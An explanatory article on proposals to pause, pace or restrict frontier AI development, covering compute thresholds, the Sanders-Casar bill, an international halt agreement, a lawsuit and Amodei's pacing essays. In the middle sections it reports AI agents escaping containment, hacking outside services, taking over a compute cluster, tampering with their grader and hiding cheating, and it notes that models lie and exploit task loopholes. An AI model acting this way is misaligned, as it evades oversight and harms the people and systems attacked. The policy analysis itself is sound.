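# Pausing frontier AI development and restricting who can use or build it: definitions, aims and policy tools

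## What a rule can restrict: training, release, use and who may build

Proposals to slow or limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what they restrict. Most concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A pause temporarily stops those it covers from making frontier models more capable. An access restriction limits who may use an existing model. A build restriction limits who may train frontier models or obtain the chips to do so. A ban has no planned end, and its supporters usually direct it at superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

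Frontier development can continue at full speed under a restriction on who may use or build AI. For example, the US export-control order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models governed who could use them, and a company under such an order can still train a successor in the same month. Such an order is probably the wrong rule for someone who wants to slow AI down.

### From chips to downloadable weights

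Developing a frontier model starts with buying or renting a very large number of chips. "Compute" means both this hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. People usually count the calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's rating in FLOP per second is then like the car's speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second without a break, would take about 29 days to reach that total.

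Chips are also the easiest part of AI development for a government to control. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a seller can withhold a physical object, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from anyone. Control is also easier because a handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips.

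Next the developer collects and cleans large amounts of text, images and other data, and training begins. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers then refine the model on narrower data and reward it for good answers. Post-training usually takes less compute, but it has recently produced a growing share of the gains in capability, and a rule that stops only giant pre-training runs would not prevent those gains.

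A developer can use a model inside the company before selling it to anyone, which is called internal deployment. A rule that takes effect at the point of sale does not cover this use. The company's researchers may have the model write code and run experiments for the next model, which is how recursive self-improvement (AI models building better AI models, which then do the same) would start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know very little about internal deployment.

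A developer can release a model to a few chosen customers first and then to the public. In both cases, most customers use the model remotely, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer keeps the weights and can watch for abuse, refuse a customer or switch the model off.

All of that control ends if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines, where nobody monitors it and its safeguards are easier to remove. Once copies have spread, nobody can recall them, and the developer cannot revise earlier choices, such as which data to include. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore puts part of the risk analysis before training, when the developer makes those choices.

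Access to a model can also help a developer build another one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which customers with API access can collect. Distillation helps followers catch up, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy. Restricting access may therefore slow the companies behind the leader without slowing the leader.

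### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Two proposals with the same name can differ in which act they restrict, whom they restrict, when the restriction ends, and what it is supposed to prevent.

The 2023 open letter that popularized the word "pause" asked all AI companies for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest public model. US export controls restrict sales of high-end chips to China rather than training itself. Heim and colleagues say the controls are meant to hamper Chinese developers' ability to build frontier models. The controls do not limit what American companies can train.

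Proposals to pause AI development often leave unclear which activities would stop. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a "capability pause" in which a single company might stop only its frontier training runs, or might also stop the small-scale research that makes later runs more effective. Under the narrower version, many ideas would keep accumulating. Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing, observed in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that most proposals at the time did not restrict research on better chips, so a company coming out of a long pause would have much more computing power available.

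The end point matters just as much, because a rule that expires on a set date, one that expires when a condition is met and one that never expires need different institutions behind them. *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues persuasively that a permanent moratorium needs international agreement and enforcement that can survive decades of technical change. Slowing AI to buy time can start with one country's ordinary safety regulation, and each measure helps somewhat even if the others fail. The post recommends giving up the word "pausing" because it blurs the two.

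### Four aims that get confused

One reason for restraint is to give safety research time to keep pace with capabilities. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says safe AI development depends on three things: progress in making new capabilities safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. On this view, restraint is useful because it allows more time for the other two. How useful that time is also depends on when the pause happens. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, argued that researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on, which is a reason to pause late, shortly before models become dangerous.

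Limits on who may use a model, and on what it will do for them, address misuse directly. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack only needs a model that is good enough, even if a better one is in training. A pause on new training therefore does little about models that people can already use, though it keeps stronger ones out of criminals' hands for as long as it lasts.

Governments also restrict AI to stay ahead of a rival state. For this aim only relative speed matters, so the natural policy is to slow the rival and go as fast as possible at home. That conflicts with giving safety researchers time, but only partly. Alexander reasons that if the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for nearly two years and still finish first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would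 have weaker American models to distill from or steal.

Another reason to slow AI development is to give people outside the AI companies time to respond. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries that defenders against cyberattacks may still be dealing with one model when an open-weight equivalent appears, and that legislatures need longer to pass a bill than companies need to produce a new generation of models. He supports "pacing", which means slowing the rate of improvement without stopping it, and insists that it is distinct from safety legislation. A person could oppose every safety requirement on AI companies and still want the frontier to move more slowly so that society can react.

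### One model, five rules

Suppose a company trains a stronger model in January, uses it for its own research in February and sells access to it through an API in April. The pause and the two restrictions could apply to this model, and so could two other rules. A waiting period temporarily bars a company from using a newly trained model to improve later ones. A safety gate holds a model back until someone accepts the evidence that it is safe. In this example, all five rules take effect on 1 January.

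| Rule | January: training | February: own research | April: sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Stops | Older models only | Older models only |
| Nine-month waiting period | Goes ahead | New model off limits until October | Goes ahead |
| Safety gate at release | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Waits for accepted evidence |
| Safety gate at internal use | Goes ahead | Waits for accepted evidence | Waits for accepted evidence |
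| Access restriction | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Approved customers only |
| Build restriction, company has permission | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Build restriction, company shut out | Stops | Older models only | Older models only |

The result in the row for the pause depends heavily on the start date. If the pause began on 1 February instead, the model would already exist, and what the company could do with it would depend on the rule's wording. One version from the AI Futures Project would have companies use all of their compute to answer requests from outside customers. Under that version, the company could sell its January model at once but could not use it for research at all.

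The same group suggests the nine-month waiting period. Under it, researchers working in February could use only models that finished training by the previous May. A model finished in January could go to customers in April, but the people who built it could not use it to build anything else until October. Companies usually use a new model internally before they release it. The group likes reversing that order because the public would have access to a capability before the company could build on it. Work on the next model would continue throughout, at whatever speed human researchers and older models could manage.

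A safety gate has no fixed duration, so a company might clear it in a week or never. If the gate applies only to release, the company can continue its research in the meantime. By the time it persuades the reviewers, it may have a stronger model that nobody outside the company has examined.

Under the access restriction, the company loses some customers and perhaps some of the revenue that would have paid for its next training run, but that run starts on schedule. The effect of the build restriction depends on whether the company has permission to build. If it does, it carries on as before, possibly with fewer competitors bidding for chips. Otherwise it has no January model, though in April it may well be able to buy access to a rival's.

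### The 2023 AI Pause Debate

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on whether to pause AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. In his summary, Alexander sorted their positions into five: a simple halt for about six months, a "surgical" halt just before AI becomes dangerous, a halt until a regulator is in place, a total stop, and no pause. The organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month halt, although many of the participants had signed the open letter in favour of it.

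David Manheim's framing essay, *What's in a Pause?* (2023), opened by complaining that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that has no details means little. He proposed a moratorium agreed among many countries. It would allow existing systems, academic work on current models, and new systems that "reasonably demonstrate that they are low risk", though he admitted that nobody had settled how to do so. Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), wanted a long pause on large training runs because he thought the field had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Belrose argued against a government moratorium on AI research, partly because safety researchers would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 on which to test their ideas. That objection is strong against a halt to all frontier training. It is much weaker against a rule that allows systems that pass review,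 provided some do pass, but Belrose doubted that real governments would write such a careful rule.

In the comments, some of her opponents said she was attacking a straw man. She replied that disagreeing with people about the likely effects of their policy is not attacking a straw man, and she had a point. Better definitions would not have ended the argument, because she also opposed a global pause that worked exactly as planned. She feared that a world government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Manheim was surprised by "how misleading the terms being used were", and thought many opponents had been arguing against something supporters of a pause were not proposing.

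Three years later, there are more terms, but their meanings are often still unclear. Leicht wrote in November 2026 that the problem with getting pacing done is that "no one knows what that means". That same month, Irving accused Alexander of attacking a strawman version of a unilateral pause. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace the frontier, but he also described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

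## Stopping frontier training until it can be done safely

People who want to stop frontier training usually believe that each new generation of models needs safety work that nobody can finish in advance. Suppose researchers need a year to understand one generation well enough to trust it, and companies produce a new one every six months. After three years there would be six generations, and researchers would understand three of them, leaving a backlog of three. The backlog would still grow if companies slowed to one generation every nine months. At one a year it would stay the same size, and during a halt researchers could clear it.

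Those numbers are only illustrative. Some of what researchers learn about one generation carries over to the next, and a slow enough pace, such as one generation every two years, would also clear the backlog. But nobody knows how long the work takes, so nobody can say what pace is slow enough.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for halting frontier training until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. They point out that developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and that nobody can adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Companies have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes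 in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in models so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

An incident from 2026 supports the claim about current models. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A halt would have kept OpenAI from building more capable agents before anyone understood what had gone wrong, though it would not have fixed the existing ones.

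A halt also has to cover models that a company keeps to itself. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A company that stopped selling new models but kept using them in its own research would keep that advantage. Stopping only the big training runs has a similar weakness, because research would continue. Lifland estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks would then delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

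Amodei, who rejects a pause, accepts part of this reasoning. He wants to carry on because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. But he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So Anthropic has a stopping condition too, though the company decides when it applies. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the research. He wants development to stop until somebody does know, which puts the burden of proof on the developers.

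### A date, a condition or no end at all

The best-known request for a fixed-term stop is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to write shared safety protocols during that time, which outside experts would audit. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. The letter exempted all other AI work, including efforts to make existing systems safer and easier to understand.

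More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

A fixed-term stop is the easiest kind to agree on because everyone can tell when it is over. But its end date doesn't depend on whether the safety work is finished. The letter's "at least" allowed for an extension but set no criteria for one.

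The alternative is to stop until some condition is met. A bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, along with strong public support.

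Those two conditions are very different in practice. Congress could pass a law next year without any progress in safety research, while scientists might take decades to agree, or never agree. A conditional stop also gives a lot of power to whoever judges whether the condition has been met, because they can end the stop early or keep it going.

A ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, although the legislature that passed it can always repeal it. A ban suits people who think nobody should build superintelligence at all. It is a poor fit for those who only want safety research to catch up, because it would remain in force even if the research succeeded.

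### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, with a licensing system to replace the pause.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill itself seems to require more. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that its text refers to a system that beats human performance in *most* domains or tasks. The difference matters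 because a model can match people at a broad range of tasks long before it beats them at most.

The second definition covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary includes overthrowing or undermining the US government in this. A system could meet this definition and still be worse than people at many ordinary tasks. Testing for this capability would be very hard, since nobody can safely let a model try.

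The pause would begin immediately and apply to work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The largest runs of 2025 probably used more than ten times that threshold, and the cluster of a hundred thousand chips described earlier would pass it in about three days. According to Stan, the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The sponsors' summary adds that the department must have a process for reviewing models.

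That condition doesn't require safety research to have caught up. A department head could end the pause sooner by hiring quickly and writing minimal rules, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the staff. The pause might therefore last six months or ten years for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to get around a shutdown command. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

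People who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. That could matter a great deal, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

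The last part of the bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through international agreements, coordination with allies, and tools such as export controls. The domestic pause would take effect regardless of these efforts. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

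#### Would it ban today's AI?

Reason objects mainly to another clause, which covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to get past restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system that shows any one of them.

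The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw models that frontier companies have already built. This objection looks correct. Scher and colleagues, who want a much stricter regime than Reason does, also describe current models as prone to lying, so the bill's trait about deceiving humans would apply too.

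Neither sponsor appears to have answered the objection directly. The closest reply came two months earlier, when Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". That fairly describes the pause, which has a compute threshold, but not the precursor clause, which Reason describes as applying to any system with a listed trait.

Some supporters may be happy for the bill to cover today's frontier models, but a ban on possessing them goes far beyond a halt on making them more capable. Read literally, the bill would take the best models away from the safety researchers who are supposed to benefit from the extra time.

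#### Support and prospects

The permanent ban has also divided people who favour a pause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) on the day the sponsors announced their plan, before they had published the text. He accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

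Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won back control in the November midterms, and Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" that would address only recursive self-improvement. He thinks it might attract some Republicans.

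A narrower bill would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement. When asked how a ban on it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once without defining it. AI companies already use models to write code and speed up experiments, so the drafters would have to decide how much of that to forbid.

### An international halt with numbers

Scher and colleagues drafted a much more specific agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. The coalition would limit training compute, chips and research, but people could keep using existing models that are safe.

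The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither for smaller ones. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and training several well-known models has already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The American pause would not cover a new run of that size, but the agreement would ban it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

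The coalition would also find the world's existing AI chips and move large groups of them into monitored facilities. Outside those sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 400 trillion operations a second each, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster could still do modest work. Reaching the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years.

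#### Why the agreement limits research

Better algorithms would eventually make any fixed limit on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one that today requires a prohibited run of 10²⁶. After a few more years, people might be able to train such models on hardware that inspectors could not reasonably track.

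Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A discovery like that during the halt could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

The agreement would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Developers could still work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Approved training runs would have to use known methods, since a new algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which makes the rule more practical than it sounds.

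They write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think that racing to superintelligence is worse. For the sake of argument, they put the risk of extinction at 10 percent. Someone who accepts that figure may well agree with them, but at one in ten thousand the drawbacks would look much too great.

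#### How it would end

The agreement has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have been solving problems for years, and experts should agree on which methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse should be in place, along with a single AI project under global monitoring, so that companies would not return to competing when the halt ends. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

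The first of these conditions may be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers would have to build their track record on models no stronger than existing ones, and success with those might not convince anyone that the methods would work on superintelligence. At some point, somebody would probably have to build a stronger model under close supervision to see whether the methods still worked. The monitored project seems designed for that, but the proposal does not explain how its managers would know that building the first such model was safe.

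Scher and colleagues considered a halt of about five years. They concluded that it might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they preferred to prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be enough if governments adopted it then. They warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI development, governments would also have to control inference (running a trained model). METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this point is getting closer. A version of the plan written now would probably need rules about what existing models may do, as well as limits on training new ones.

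### Pausing at home first

A treaty of this kind would take a long time to negotiate. The United States could act alone much more quickly by adopting the AI Futures Project's rule, which reserves all of a company's compute for outside customers. The group thinks the government could impose it with little preparation. Any compute that customers did not need would sit idle.

The rule is simple because nobody has to decide which experiments are dangerous. A company would have no compute for training or its own research, but it could still earn money from the models it sells, which should make a pause less damaging to the company than a shutdown.

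Some progress would continue during a pause. Companies could stockpile training data, and their engineers could find ways to run models more cheaply. A company might also sell an outside firm access to its models, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' activity.

A bigger problem is that safety researchers inside the companies would also lose their compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt them, but it worries that regulators could not tell safety research from capabilities research, and much of the work is both. Researchers elsewhere could still pay for access like any other customer and test a model's behaviour, but many experiments on how a model works or how to train it differently require the weights. In its simplest form, the rule would give safety research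 more time while preventing some of the best-placed people from doing it. The group calls the rule a stopgap until better measures allow training to resume, and the loss of this research is a good reason to keep it short.

When the group first published this idea, its members disagreed about whether it was time to slow development aggressively. Some thought that doing so immediately would clearly be good, while others expected it to make little difference. By 1 December 2026, Lifland was presenting an immediate pause on AI research and development as the group's view.

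Lifland thinks that pausing before reaching a deal with China would gain time and show the Chinese government that the United States was serious. The two countries could then negotiate a slowdown based on either the AI Futures Project's plan or the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

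This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a domestic pause makes no sense without a treaty, since here the pause is a way to get the treaty. But the AI Futures Project thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so the talks would have to produce an agreement within that time. An American government would also have to be willing to resume training if the talks failed. China's leaders might doubt that it would, and could then just prolong the talks.

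### Asking a court for a halt

Four nonprofits have gone to court rather than wait for Congress or China. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe.

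The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. By 13 November, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

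Private parties who sue under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show when the main harm is a disaster that has not happened. They must also persuade a judge that building a more capable model is unlawful or unfair, even though no statute forbids it. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, so Chinese developers and any American start-up that the plaintiffs had not sued could continue.

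The Alliance for Secure AI is a slightly surprising plaintiff, since only seven weeks earlier it had asked for a more measured approach than the Sanders and Casar bill. Perhaps it sees a court order as more measured because a judge can lift one at any time. But the judge would have no regulator's rules or accepted scientific standard for deciding when the companies had become safe enough to resume.

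## Slowing the rate of progress without stopping it

Supporters of pacing agree that safety work is falling behind, but they would slow AI companies rather than stop them. AI models now do part of the research that produces better models, so each improvement can shorten the wait for the next. Suppose the next generation takes twelve months to build, and each generation lets researchers build its successor in two-thirds of the time. The gaps between generations would then be twelve months, eight months, a little over five and about three and a half. Safety tests that take six months would fit into the first two gaps but none of the later ones. A rule that kept the gaps from falling below six months would leave time for the tests, and people would still get the better models.

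On this view a full stop costs too much. It would delay medical and economic benefits and might hand the American lead to China.

### How much AI research AI already does

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, has reviewed the evidence, and some of the most direct comes from Anthropic. According to IFP, Anthropic's findings over eight months suggest that its models have rapidly become good at the open-ended tasks its technical staff work on, where the problem is not clearly specified and the model has to think of several approaches and choose among them. In a long-running experiment on speeding up AI training, the models now do significantly better than people with the same limited time.

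Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and doing well on an assigned task is only part of research. IFP finds less clear evidence of fast improvement in "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying, than in software engineering.

The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. METR used trends like these to make a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have named 2028 as the year for full automation.

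All this may not make models improve faster. In August the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its benchmarks. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is better evidence for the pacing camp but covers only one company.

### The statement of July 2026

The word "pacing" caught on because of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), passed 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*), and eventually reached 1,386. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, several co-founders of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

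They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argue that automated research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, so society may need the option to slow down. They say this option does not exist today, because each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone and nobody has a way to slow all of them together.

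Both people who think AI is moving at the right speed and people who want to stop immediately could sign that. The personal comments beneath *Pacing the Frontier* show a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Sutskever warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

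IFP rightly complains that the signatories gave no specific justification for their claims and that their request could cover many different policies. But a more specific request would probably have lost many signatures, and it is remarkable that people who run research at rival companies asked for a way to slow all of those companies down.

### Amodei's two reasons

Dario Amodei signed the statement, and on 12 September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies should start slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

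One was the speed of progress since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in July. Besides hacking Hugging Face, the escaped agents took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked other outside services. Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

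The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same level of misalignment could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for the timing or the damage figure. The incident supports his broader point that companies need to fix this behaviour before their models become much stronger, but it doesn't settle whether they should slow down or stop. People who want a halt also cite it.

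Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when the Future of Life Institute called for one in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He writes that studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Scott Alexander used similar reasoning in 2023 to argue for pausing late.

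His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
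3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. That is a good reason to distrust a pace that the companies choose among themselves, but a weaker objection to a law that applies to all of them.

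### Why he still rejects a pause

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause. He disagrees with supporters of a halt mainly because he believes companies can build AI safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

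In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement would probably also be needed, which Amodei says little about in November. Pacing at home might work if safety research needs only one or two extra years, but not if it needs ten.

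### Five principles for a law

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
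3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to build better ones.
5. An agency would pace the frontier itself.

For the fifth element, Amodei suggested two methods in September. The government could limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, or it could block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. According to a follow-up post by Parekh, Amodei now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers caps on compute.

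Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has also said pacing does not mean stopping innovation. But Parekh observes that OpenAI's essay includes no waiting period and no role for the government. Although the two companies now use similar language, only Amodei has proposed a specific way for a government to slow them down.

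### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period that would start when a company finishes training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. The law would initially set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

The rule avoids having to decide exactly when AI-assisted research becomes recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum that starts with mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, for which companies have used models for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved or able to follow the process. He thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should do it. A waiting period allows companies to use AI at every point on the spectrum, as long as they wait a while before using their newest model.

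During the waiting period, the company can still sell the new model and train another, and its researchers can keep using the best model that has already cleared the wait, which is usually only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) give this as the reason the delay they calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* is so short.

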